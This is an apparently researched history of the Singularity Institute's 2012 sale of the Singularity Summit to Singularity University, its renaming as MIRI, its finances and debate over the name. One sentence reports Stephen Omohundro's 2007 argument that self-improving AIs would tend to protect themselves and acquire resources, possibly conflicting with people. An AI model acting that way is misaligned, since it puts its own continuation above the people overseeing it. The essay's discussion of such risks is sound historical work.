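# The 2012 Sale of the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and the Renaming of the Singularity Institute

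## Two organisations and a conference that shared the word "singularity"

The Singularity Summit was a yearly conference on artificial intelligence and other future technologies. The Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit, ran it from 2006 to 2012. The institute focused on the danger and promise of AI more capable than people. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University (SU), a Silicon Valley education business, and gave up its name as part of the sale. The next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Most people in AI safety (work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) now know it by that name.

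Both organisations used the word "singularity" and had ties to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who had made the word famous. Neither had grown out of the other, and their daily work had little in common.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Futurists borrowed the term from physics, where a singularity is the point inside a black hole at which the known laws stop making sense, and used it for several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the institute, gave the clearest classification of these uses. He described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

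Accelerating change is Kurzweil's version of the singularity. It holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the coming decades will bring more change than people expect from their own past experience. In the strong form of this claim, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a careful forecaster can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. In 2006, for example, Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person) by 2029.

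The original sense of "singularity", the event horizon, comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The idea is that once technology produces minds smarter than ours, the future becomes very strange. In the strong version, it becomes wholly unpredictable, because nobody can work out what a much smarter mind will do without being that smart. Yudkowsky's example is that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level.

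The third idea, the intelligence explosion, goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good and is the one Yudkowsky holds. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to only 0.9 of another, the series would peter out after a total of ten improvements. Above one, it keeps growing until it runs into physical limits.

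Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these together. The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and out to 2099 means predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable. It also assumes a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break.

The meanings also call for different work. If technology is advancing along a smooth curve, it makes sense to teach capable people what is coming and how to use it, which is what SU did. If an AI might improve itself very quickly, its initial goals matter most, and the Singularity Institute worked on those. Vinge's meaning gave neither organisation much to do, though it made good newspaper copy. The San Francisco Chronicle's preview of the first Summit, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society,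 described the singularity as a horizon beyond which nobody can see.

Joshua Fox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, matched the two organisations to the two meanings in much this way. He also argued that SU had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because it taught next-generation technology and spent little time on the transformed world Kurzweil expected around the 2040s. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied that SU would surely contest this, because it aimed to help people contribute to accelerating change or at least ride the wave. Muehlhauser seems right, since SU was working on the early, slow part of the accelerating change that Kurzweil described.

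Yudkowsky's sense of the word has since returned to general use. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying the world is in its "foothills".

### The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012

The institute originally aimed to build the technology it later warned about. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose on Form 990, the public tax return that US charities file, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was the institute's term for advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for people. In 2001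 the institute published a long document on how to create one and began writing a programming language, Flare, which it abandoned in 2003. During those years, Yudkowsky realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

The institute's stated purpose changed accordingly. From 2007 its tax returns included "safe, stable" AI and fostering a community of researchers, and from 2010 they also included improving humanity's odds of surviving future technology. The website was slower to change. In the spring of 2006, a reader commenting on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* quoted passages in which the institute promised to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and asked how that was consistent with being afraid of it. The institute's side replied that some of its pages were four or five years out of date, and that it was not confident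 an intelligence explosion would turn out well.

The Singularity Institute was a very small operation. Its big fundraiser of 2005–06 had a target of $100,000, which Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, matched. In 2009 the institute reported the theft of $118,803, more than that whole target. Its summer drive in 2012 brought in $150,000 from donors and another $150,000 from matching backers. In MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser interviewed a supporter who had given $200 a month since 2004. His donations totalled a little over $20,000, which made him the institute's eighth-largest publicly listed donor.

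After 2006, the institute put much of its effort into promoting rationality. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on clear thinking, known as the Sequences, and in February 2009 used them to start LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality. Muehlhauser explained in the comments under Fox's essay that writing about high technology had not attracted enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways". So Yudkowsky set out to gather and train such people first, and the institute returned to AI once it had them. Fox had stumbled on the institute's website in 2005 and so doubted that anyone needed this detour, but conceded the point. LessWrong became a main source of recruits. In 2012 the institute moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

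Research lagged far behind. Muehlhauser reported in August 2012 that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all earlier years combined. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he told supporters that for 12 years it had "largely focused on movement-building" through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes.

### Singularity University, 2008 to 2012

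SU had money and powerful friends from the start. Peter Diamandis, who chaired the X Prize Foundation and promoted private spaceflight, got the idea from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He and Kurzweil founded SU with several others in September 2008, at a conference hosted by NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, and Kurzweil became chancellor. NASA (2009) announced a lease for the school at its research park and at first listed the Ames director, Pete Worden, among the founders. It later corrected the announcement to say that Worden had hosted the meeting and offered advice, and that no NASA employee had a part in running SU.

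Despite its name, SU had no accreditation and awarded no ordinary degrees. It offered a nine-week summer programme for graduate students, a ten-day course for managers and a three-day one for chief executives. The curriculum covered ten fields, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, energy, space, finance and entrepreneurship. AI, robotics and cognitive computing together made up one of the ten.

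Scientific American's *Singularity University* put the summer tuition at $25,000 and the first class at about 40 students, with hopes of 120 the following year. One student's tuition was more than the Singularity Institute's eighth-largest listed donor had given in eight years. If all the students paid in full, the first summer brought in about $1 million.

By the end of 2012, Singularity University's corporate partners included Google, Cisco, GE, Genentech, Nokia and Autodesk, and it had taught students and industry leaders from more than 70 countries (Singularity University, 2012). In November 2012, three weeks before it announced the Summit deal, it acquired Singularity Hub, a news site about emerging technology.

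### The Summit, 2006 to 2012

The first Summit was held on Saturday, 13 May 2006, in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. Admission was free. The hall had room for around 1,800, and Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006) reported two days beforehand that the event was full, with a waiting list. Kurzweil gave the keynote. The other speakers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who appeared by video from Maine.

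Accounts of who founded the summit vary by source and date. In the announcement of the sale, SU credited the Singularity Institute in the opening paragraph and Kurzweil and Thiel further down. MIRI's web page, *Singularity Summit*, lists all three. The press release in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) names Kurzweil, Thiel and Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director at the time. Other accounts add Yudkowsky. In the summit's second year, Emerson himself took the credit, writing "I have created the summit" in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007).

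The documents from 2006 are more modest than any of these. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement that Yudkowsky (2006) passed on to a mailing list, lists Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program as host and the institute as one of six co-sponsors, alongside Thiel's hedge fund and Kurzweil's website. Emerson wrote to Fight Aging! to insist that this was "a Stanford event" and not the institute's, though he was the institute's press contact for it and moderated it with Thiel. Most likely, Emerson did much of the organising, Stanford lent the hall and its reputation, Thiel helped pay, and Kurzweil drew the crowd. From 2007, the institute clearly ran the summit.

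The free Stanford event had cost $110,000, which the institute and its sponsors covered. The Summit began charging in 2007, when it moved to San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts for two days at $50 a ticket. Ronald Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600, although a commenter's figure of $50,000 in ticket income would mean about 1,000 tickets. The Summits had so far attracted press coverage but lost money. The 2008 event ran for one day in a small San Jose theatre, and donors promised to give two dollars for every dollar of registrations.

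The price of a weekend ticket then jumped to $498 for the 2009 conference in New York, which more than 800 people attended, according to Courtney Boyd Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes. Two London hedge fund managers told her they had flown in because the singularity mattered to their long-term investments. The conference then alternated between San Francisco and New York. By August 2012 a ticket for that October's Summit cost $635, and the price was about to rise again.

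A fair amount of the 2007 Summit was about the danger from AI. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity", and Yudkowsky gave one talk on the three schools and another on Friendly AI. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, which could bring them into conflict with people. Other speakers discussed how to give a machine a conscience, or whether only governments should own dangerous AIs.

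Later programmes were much broader. MIRI's page lists the talks from every year, and by a rough count of titles, about three of the 31 entries for 2009 plainly concern making AI safe or the scale of catastrophic risks. The count is one of 21 for 2010 (a talk on why characters are the key to Friendly AI), one of 24 for 2011 (Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI) and one of 17 for 2012 (Muehlhauser on the singularity's "promise and peril"). Titles can mislead. Omohundro's 2007 title gives no hint of danger, and a generous reader could add two or three talks to each year. Even so, most of the stage time went to other subjects, including ageing, brain scanning, personal genomics, economic stagnation, the history of violence, and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. A talk on self-driving cars was a crowd favourite at the 2009 Summit. A blogger for The New Atlantis, a technology journal, thought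 the philosopher David Chalmers gave far and away the best talk of that Summit's first day, because he went straight to whether the singularity would happen at all.

### Kurzweil on both sides

Both of SU's co-founders had taken part in the conference before SU bought it. Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits, in 2007 by video link, and Diamandis spoke at the 2008 Summit, five weeks after SU's founding.

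Kurzweil's formal tie to the institute is less clear. Fox, relying partly on Wikipedia, listed him as a board member from 2007 to 2010. Muehlhauser answered that Kurzweil had attended one board meeting at most. As far as he could tell from the minutes, Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and Kurzweil "didn't know he was on the Board" for most of the time the institute counted him as a member. Muehlhauser joined only in 2011 and said he had no first-hand knowledge, but a director would be unlikely to make this up about his own organisation. His account suggests that Kurzweil gave the institute his name and his speeches but little direction.

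### DeepMind and the 2010 Summit

The Summit's most consequential business may have been Demis Hassabis's attempt to meet offstage with Thiel, who funded the conference. In August 2010 Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, spoke there about building artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. His slides carried the name of a then-unknown company, DeepMind. Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and used the lecture as cover for getting a minute with Thiel.

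Hassabis refused to be interviewed for that article, and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous. He did talk to the New York Times for *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), and the two accounts are consistent. He said he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to use chess to engage him. Yudkowsky introduced them, and they met at a party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. The newspaper does not mention the Summit, but MIRI's programme for the 2010 Summit lists talks by both Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg, who also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky.

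The institute had thus helped DeepMind find its first major investor, even though it feared careless AI development and DeepMind meant to build general AI. Thiel and his fund put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. DeepMind's founders said they took the risks of AI seriously, and they later made an outside ethics board a condition of selling the company. Google bought it in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson or $650 million according to the Times.

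## What the two organisations announced, and what the accounts show

SU approached the institute in late 2011 about buying the Summit, and the two sides closed the deal a year later, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). Around the time of the approach, Michael Vassar, the president who had built up the conference, left the institute to join Panacea Research, and Muehlhauser took over.

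The institute does not seem to have been looking for a buyer. Its strategic plan of August 2011 listed running the Summit fourth among its top four priorities for the coming year, with research first. It did not agree to negotiate until mid-2012. Muehlhauser later explained, in the outreach section of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), that the institute had provisionally decided to cut back its public outreach if the sale went through, and would otherwise have kept running the Summit.

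So the institute prepared the 2012 Summit without knowing whether it would run another. That July, around the time it began negotiating, it moved its website to singularity.org, where about 15,000 people visited each month. By December it had agreed to give up the address.

The institute held its last Summit on 13 and 14 October 2012 at the Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium in San Francisco, the venue given in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The speakers included Kurzweil, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, and Peter Norvig of Google. On 6 December, three weeks after buying Singularity Hub, SU announced that it had also bought the Summit.

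### What SU bought

In its press release, Singularity University said it was acquiring the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org domain. The institute would continue under a new name, which it had yet to choose, and would remain a co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years".

The institute told its own supporters less. In its December newsletter, the Singularity Institute said it would change its name as part of the agreement, "to reduce brand confusion", but did not mention that SU was buying the old name or the domain. The institute may well have wanted to end the confusion, and Muehlhauser gave that reason in SU's release, but the contract would have forced a change either way, because the institute had sold its name. A donor who read only the newsletter could have taken the change for a courtesy between two organisations with similar names.

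The co-production clause was vague and probably worth little to the institute, which seems to have gained a credit on the programme more than a say in it. Muehlhauser later described the clause as covering "the next couple years" and requiring minimal effort from his staff, with SU deciding when any future Summit would happen.

Neither side published a price, a payment schedule or a deadline for the institute's new name. SU was writing for customers and corporate partners, and the institute was writing for donors, so neither had much reason to explain how they had agreed on a price or what they had argued about.

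MIRI later put its new name into many of its old web pages. In the web copy of the January newsletter, Muehlhauser looks back on a year of running the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", although the organisation did not take that name until three weeks later. The web copy of the December fundraising appeal uses the new name while promising a name change. The editing seems otherwise harmless. A subscriber forwarded the Singularity Institute newsletter to several mailing lists on 18 December 2012, and the passage about the sale in that copy matches the web version except for a missing bracket. The old pages are therefore good evidence of the terms of the sale but poor evidence of when the new name came into use.

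### Why SU wanted it

SU planned to make the Summit bigger and organise it around SU's own courses. It named eight subjects: AI and robotics, energy and the environment, biotechnology, medicine and neuroscience, computing and networks, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship, and design. Rob Nail, SU's chief executive, said the Summit would enrich SU's teaching and extend its global network.

In the same release, SU described the Summit as a leading conference "focused on Artificial Intelligence", yet AI would now share one of eight tracks with robotics. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the institute's own programmes had already moved a long way from AI and SU was proposing to formalise that shift.

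The purchase also gave SU more control over the word "singularity". Within a month it had acquired a news site, a conference, a web address and the name of the only other prominent organisation that might be mistaken for it. Muehlhauser told supporters that the deal gave SU "a key asset in the singularity brand space". SU never gave this as a motive, but it would not have needed the institute's name if it had only wanted a conference.

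Nail added that SU was proud to support the institute's research on the implications of AI. SU's money would in fact pay for some of that research.

### Why the institute sold

The institute needed money. According to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax returns, the institute spent $955,744 in 2011, slightly more than it took in, and ended the year with net assets of $430,443. Those assets would have covered about five months of spending at the 2011 rate. Muehlhauser said in SU's release that the proceeds would help the institute expand its technical research, and that it was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

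He also thought the institute had gathered enough supporters to change direction. His slogan for donors was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that years of movement-building had produced qualified researchers whom the institute could now hire if it had the money. CFAR was already separate, so selling the Summit removed the institute's other large non-research programme.

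The institute had just tried the kind of research it had in mind. From 11 to 17 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI at its Berkeley office. The main aim was to learn how large such a team should be and whether a week was enough to make progress on such problems. The participants estimated that their result was enough for one to three papers.

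Most likely, the institute already wanted to do more research and SU's money let it move faster. Research was at the top of its list of priorities before SU approached it, so it did not invent the pivot to research to justify the sale. But it would have kept running the Summit without a buyer, so it did not think the conference was a waste of time.

The institute had a respectable case for keeping the Summit. In 2011 a LessWrong reader who was considering donating went through the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). He found that ticket sales and sponsorship had kept pace with the conference's rising costs, and that it had made a surplus in 2010, though he had expected it to lose money. He thought it could become a reliable source of income, and that it attracted press coverage and future donors without detracting from the institute's other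 work. He wrote that losing it "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future".

Muehlhauser later had some evidence against the part about donors. In the fundraising section of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), he reported asking nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 that year how they first came across the organisation. About 35 replied. Twenty-one had come through Yudkowsky's blog posts, four through his fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and about ten through all other routes combined, including the Summit. The survey somewhat understates the Summit's contribution, since it missed anyone who stopped giving once the Summit had gone, and Muehlhauser noted that some supporters used to buy tickets instead of donating. Still, seven years of Summits seem to have produced few of the large donors who stayed.

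Practical considerations also favoured a sale. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had organised the Summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012, and she moved to Michigan at the end of 2012. Vassar had also left, so the institute had lost the two people it credited with making the conference what it was. Willey's departure cannot have started the negotiations, and the sale was one of the reasons she left, but a 2013 Summit would have needed a new organiser.

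### The "successful exit"

In the January newsletter, Muehlhauser thanked Vassar for making the Summit valuable enough that SU had wanted to buy it, and called this "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit". In a start-up exit, founders and investors sell their company for cash. A charity has no shareholders to pay, so the institute kept the cash and could spend it on its mission.

The comparison is fair for the conference. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577 to run, and the conference did not cover its costs until 2010. By 2012 it could charge high prices, and another organisation wanted it. But the institute also sold its own name, and founders who sell a company do not usually have to rename themselves afterwards. Whether the institute got a good price depends on what SU paid.

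### Looking for the price

Muehlhauser told donors that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than to day-to-day operations. He never said how large the fund was. The arrangement suited the institute, which opened its winter appeal on the day of the sale and had to explain why it still needed gifts. Donors had given $93,000 towards the $115,000 target by the January newsletter, and a group of larger donors was matching every dollar.

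The fund seems to have been a promise by the institute rather than a legal restriction. In its 2014 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI classed all $1,778,189 of its net assets at the end of 2013 as unrestricted. It classed $681,566 of its net assets at the end of 2014 as temporarily restricted. Some of that may have been the Friendly AI money, or it may all have come from donors who attached conditions to their gifts.

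Siviq's yearly totals do not appear to reveal the price. The nonprofit took in $1,633,946 in 2012 and spent $1,314,099. In 2013 it took in $1,722,383 and spent $702,093, a surplus of $1,020,290. The 2014 return repeats the 2013 totals and breaks them down, so those are reliable. The 2012 totals come from Siviq's summary, but the surplus they imply is within $2,000 of the rise in net assets that year.

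More than half of the increase in the surplus from 2012 came from a $612,000 fall in spending, so that surplus of about a million dollars is not a measure of SU's payment. MIRI had no Summit to stage, and CFAR, whose costs and donations had been mixed with the institute's for much of 2012, now paid its own expenses. MIRI also had an unusually good year for gifts. Jed McCaleb, who had helped create the cryptocurrency XRP, gave it XRP worth $525,000, which MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) described as a one-time outlier. Without McCaleb's gift, the surplus would have been about $495,000.

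A better method is to subtract the income that plainly did not come from SU and see what remains. Donations are easy to remove, but programme income, which before 2013 was mainly Summit tickets and sponsorship, has to be calculated. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), the filing for 2016, gives total programme income of $338,506 for 2012 to 2016. Subtracting the $43,420 for 2013 to 2016 leaves $295,086 for 2012. A similar five-year total in the 2014 return gives the same figure to within a dollar.

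| Year | Donations | Programme income | Everything else | Total revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $5 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,212 | $282,133 | $11 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,805 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $391,761 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

"Everything else" rose from $11 to a third of a million dollars in the year of the sale, and stayed high the year after.

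MIRI's 2013 return indicates roughly how much money was involved. It lists $388,682 of investment income, which covers interest, dividends and gains on assets sold. Interest and similar income came to $22,876, so the gains were about $366,000. A payment for a conference and a brand would naturally appear there. Profits on cryptocurrency would too, but MIRI's XRP cannot explain most of the sum. By late March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of McCaleb's gift for $227,000. That quarter was worth about $131,000 when he gave it, so the profit was at most about $96,000, and some of it may belong to 2014. Ordinary investments would not have earned the remaining $270,000, since MIRI began 2013 with total assets of only $758,388.

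The gap in 2012 is harder to explain. Only $481 of it was interest. The donation figures come from a table of past income that leaves out gains on assets, so a first payment from SU in December could explain the gap. But the table also leaves out what the tax authority calls "unusual grants", so one large, exceptional gift would produce the same gap. The 2014 return lists donations for 2012 as about $51,000 higher than the 2016 return does, which would reduce the gap to about $281,000.

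The 2014 return gave investment income for 2012 as $1,000,268, which looks very much like a round million plus a little bank interest. MIRI cannot have received that much from investments in 2012, because subtracting donations and programme income from the year's revenue leaves only a third of that amount. By the 2016 return the figure had become $481. Whoever filled in the earlier form may have entered the full sale price by mistake, although MIRI had received only part of it, or the entry may have been an unrelated error. The same table overstated donations for 2013 by $288,000 compared with the return's front page.

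Payment by instalments would explain several entries in MIRI's accounts. Until 2014 MIRI used cash accounting, which records income when it is received rather than when it is owed, so each instalment would have appeared in the year it was paid. When MIRI changed its method in 2014, it had to make an adjustment of $663,840 for earlier income and costs that the cash accounts had not yet counted. At the end of 2014 other parties owed it $307,971. A year later this had fallen to $122,740, according to the Siviq data. Customers would not normally owe hundreds of thousands of dollars to a small charity that sold ebooks and ran workshops. SU is the obvious candidate for the debtor, though none of these entries names it.

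Two combinations of these figures come to about $1 million, but they cannot both be the price. The 2012 gap and the 2014 adjustment add up to $996,000, which is right only if SU paid nothing in 2013. The 2012 gap, the 2013 gains and the debt outstanding at the end of 2014 add up to $1,006,000, which is right only if SU paid about a third of the price in 2013. With this many figures to choose from, some combination was likely to fall near a round number by chance. If SU paid in 2013 and the whole adjustment was also its debt, the price would be closer to $1.4 million.

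These figures allow only a guess, and the best one is that SU paid about $1 million over several years. Readers can check it against the 2012 and 2013 returns and the accountant's review reports for those years, which MIRI lists on its *Transparency and Financials* page. If the guess is right, SU paid more than three times what the institute took in from all its programmes in 2012, before expenses, and about as much as all the institute's donors gave that year.

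## What people around the institute said about the name and the conference

Six months before the sale, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to suggest a new name for the institute. His post, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012), described a potential supporter who had come across the institute's website and wanted to know whether its mission was worth caring about. He asked an AI researcher for an opinion on the institute's short summary. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves. But the summary did not mention accelerating change, and the institute's researchers tended to be agnostic about Moore's law.

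Muehlhauser attributed the misunderstanding to the success of *The Singularity Is Near*. Since 2005, he wrote, most people had understood "the singularity" to mean accelerating change, and he wondered how many smart people the institute was missing because they thought it was arguing for Kurzweil's forecasts. A friend in Britain never used the word when talking about the risks of AI, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". Muehlhauser suggested four names to start with: the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research.

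On 19 June 2012, Muehlhauser told readers in his post that the institute "almost certainly" would not change its name within the next year, although it had known for about half a year that SU wanted the Summit. The institute changed its name seven months later. The post's date comes from a list of links under *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, an earlier request for help naming what became CFAR.

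Muehlhauser probably meant what he said. The following month, the institute moved its website to singularity.org, a domain it had bought from someone else. (A commenter called matt, correcting a remark in Fox's essay, said the previous owner had behaved honestly throughout the sale.) An organisation that expected to hand over the address by the winter is unlikely to have bought it and moved its website there. Muehlhauser also wrote that the name change was not originally his idea, but he didn't say whose it was. It may have been SU's. Whoever suggested it, he had his own reason to drop "singularity" before the institute agreed to sell it.

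### What readers made of the proposal

Several readers had seen the problem themselves or could easily imagine it. One knew of "a prestigious academic type" who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another thought a famous researcher or donor might avoid the word "singularity" even if they supported the work. A third warned that explaining the different meanings could make things worse, because someone who already associated the singularity with Kurzweil could take the explanation for a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with technology curves.

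The sceptics asked whether anyone had rigorous evidence, since a new name would be expensive and risky and Muehlhauser had offered only anecdotes. One of them also questioned the main anecdote, suggesting that the AI researcher had perhaps read the summary, or at least skimmed it. Its first paragraph described AI that would "snowball" through a "cascade of self-improvements", which sounds a lot like accelerating change to a hurried reader. If so, the institute needed a clearer summary or a tag-line such as "Pioneering safe-AI research", either of which would have been much cheaper than a new name.

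This is a good objection, and Muehlhauser's story is not enough to answer it, because he was only guessing that the researcher had not read the summary. But the institute could not easily have collected better evidence. It learned of such mistakes only when somebody reported them, as another reader pointed out, and so it never heard from the people who saw the name, thought of Kurzweil and moved on.

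One commenter argued that the old name was also useful, because people interested in accelerating change would naturally run into the institute, and some of them were smart and comfortable with strange ideas. The commenter thought Louie Helm, later MIRI's deputy director, had found it that way. Muehlhauser partly supported this in the discussion of Fox's essay, where he listed Helm, Fox and Edwin Evans among the useful people who had come through the institute's writing about AI. Evans was one of eight donors who provided the matching money for the winter 2012 appeal. It is unclear how many of the people Muehlhauser named came because of the word "singularity" rather than the ideas.

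The angriest replies came from a commenter called private_messaging, who thought the whole exercise was dishonest. This commenter believed that "singularity" helped outsiders identify a crank organisation easily, and that a "Center for AI Safety" that did nothing about the safety of self-driving cars would mislead its donors. Another reader asked for a moderator to step in. But one person conceded that a more euphemistic name would look suspicious, and that most people took "AI" to mean the ordinary, limited kind. Somebody else answered that the old name was the misleading one, because Kurzweil was associated with "singularity". By private_messaging's standard, the name the institute finally chose was worse than "Center for AI Safety", since it revealed even less about what the institute believed.

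A commenter who rated the brand highly suggested moving most of the staff into a new organisation for AI risk and leaving the Singularity Institute to sponsor the Summit, which is close to what later happened. The split would also have helped with people who thought the institute only ran the Summit, and the commenter knew at least one. Another reader liked the idea but objected that the Summit provided much of the institute's revenue. The institute's programmes, mainly the Summit, did bring in about 30% of its gross revenue in 2011, though the conference also cost a lot to run. Selling the Summit to SU gave the institute the separation and some money to replace the lost income.

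Another reader suggested selling the naming rights to a technology company, and someone replied with the example "The IBM Institute for AI Safety". The institute eventually sold its old name.

### Mistaken for SU, or linked to Kurzweil

In Singularity University's announcement of the sale, Muehlhauser said the institute would change its name to prevent "future confusion about the identity of the two organizations". He had described a different problem in June. His LessWrong post did not mention SU, which came up only once in the long discussion below it, when a commenter remarked that people in SU circles said "Singularity" to mean the university. In December he said only that the meaning of the word had "broadened". Kurzweil had co-founded the business that issued the press release, so Muehlhauser could hardly have called Kurzweil's version "a bit mental" there.

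Confusion with Singularity University (SU) and association with Kurzweil's ideas were separate problems, though people often treated them as one. Someone could mistake the institute for SU because the names were alike, without having any opinion about Kurzweil, or could know the two were separate and still assume that the institute believed in Kurzweil's curves of technological progress.

Most accounts of people confusing the institute with SU come from LessWrong discussions of the new name in early 2013, after the institute had already given that confusion as its reason for the change. One commenter said that people confused the two all the time. Another asked who did, having seen it happen online only once, in a British newspaper article. The reply was that almost everyone who was not deeply familiar with either organisation did, "including almost every press person".

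Both could have been right, since the doubter was talking about what people published and the reply was about conversations. A journalist could confuse the two in an interview and be corrected before the article came out.

Others also described people confusing the institute with SU. After somebody from the institute told a correspondent that SU had acquired the Summit from it, the man wrote back to offer his product "now that you have acquired the Singularity Summit". Another commenter had stayed with a friend in the Bay Area who claimed to know loads of people at the institute but kept naming people the commenter didn't know, who turned out to be from SU. These mistakes wasted time and caused some embarrassment, but nobody reported losing a researcher or a large donation because of them.

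The association with Kurzweil seems to have done more damage. The AI researcher Muehlhauser described had based advice to a potential supporter on it. One LessWrong reader said that people in the pub who had heard of the singularity responded to the institute's name with "ah, Kurzweil!". Another reader's colleague thought of an episode of the television series *Fringe* about uploading minds. But the association had impressed one reader, who had half confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and credited him with Kurzweil's work on character-recognition software.

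An anonymous commenter reported that academics often could not tell the institute from Kurzweil's other ventures, regarded SU as "some sort of scam" because of its fees, and thought the idea of exponential change naive. On this account, SU's fees as well as Kurzweil's forecasts hurt the institute's reputation in academia. This is one person's impression, but it matters because academics were the people the institute most needed to persuade if it was going to hire mathematicians and computer scientists.

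Kurzweil's link to the institute was also partly real. He had spoken at every Summit, and the institute had counted him as a director. Even a regular reader of LessWrong could be wrong about his current role. In January 2013 one such reader, commenting on Muehlhauser's June post, included him in a list of institute advisers who were trying to build general AI. Another reader could not find him on the institute's website, and the commenter withdrew the claim because Kurzweil was no longer an adviser.

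Almost any new name would have stopped people from mistaking the institute for SU. To end its association with Kurzweil, the institute had to drop the word "singularity", and it probably also had to stop running a conference at which he was a main attraction. One reader suggested the name "Singularity Institute for Machine Ethics", which would have done little about either problem. The sale dealt with both, although the institute publicly took credit only for ending the confusion with SU.

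All of this testimony comes from the institute's side, and mostly from one website. Muehlhauser was the only person who mentioned confusion in SU's announcement. It is unclear whether SU's students, customers or sponsors ever mistook SU for the institute, or whether SU minded.

### What the Summit did for the institute

The conference had critics before anyone offered to buy it. In *Singularity PR Dupes?* (2009), Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias the year before, asked whether the organisers were using their speakers' reputations to make their own claims about the singularity look credible, even if the speakers talked about something else. He wondered how many of the distinguished speakers agreed with those claims, and how fair the strategy was.

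Fox, a research associate of the institute, later described the Summit in much the same way, but as a compliment. He called it the institute's "premier PR mechanism" and said that well-known speakers tacitly endorsed the institute's seriousness, "if not its views", by appearing. If he was right, then as the Summit drifted away from AI, famous speakers on other subjects drew an audience and lent the institute some respectability, but told that audience little about why the institute existed.

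A commenter called Larks, who had donated to the institute before, was glad it had sold the Summit. Larks told Fox that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who "didn't really agree with us", and expected to donate more than if the institute had kept the conference. The LessWrong reader who went through the tax returns in 2011 had taken the opposite view of the Summit's value.

Judging by MIRI's January newsletter, Muehlhauser had mixed feelings. He praised Vassar's work on the conference but thought his most significant contribution might be the local communities he had started in New York and helped to create in the Bay Area. Several of the institute's staff, including Amy Willey, came from the New York group. Muehlhauser also credited Vassar with building relationships with academics such as the prominent philosopher David Chalmers, so the old name did not put off every academic.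 Chalmers had used the word himself in two papers that introduced the singularity to mainstream philosophers.

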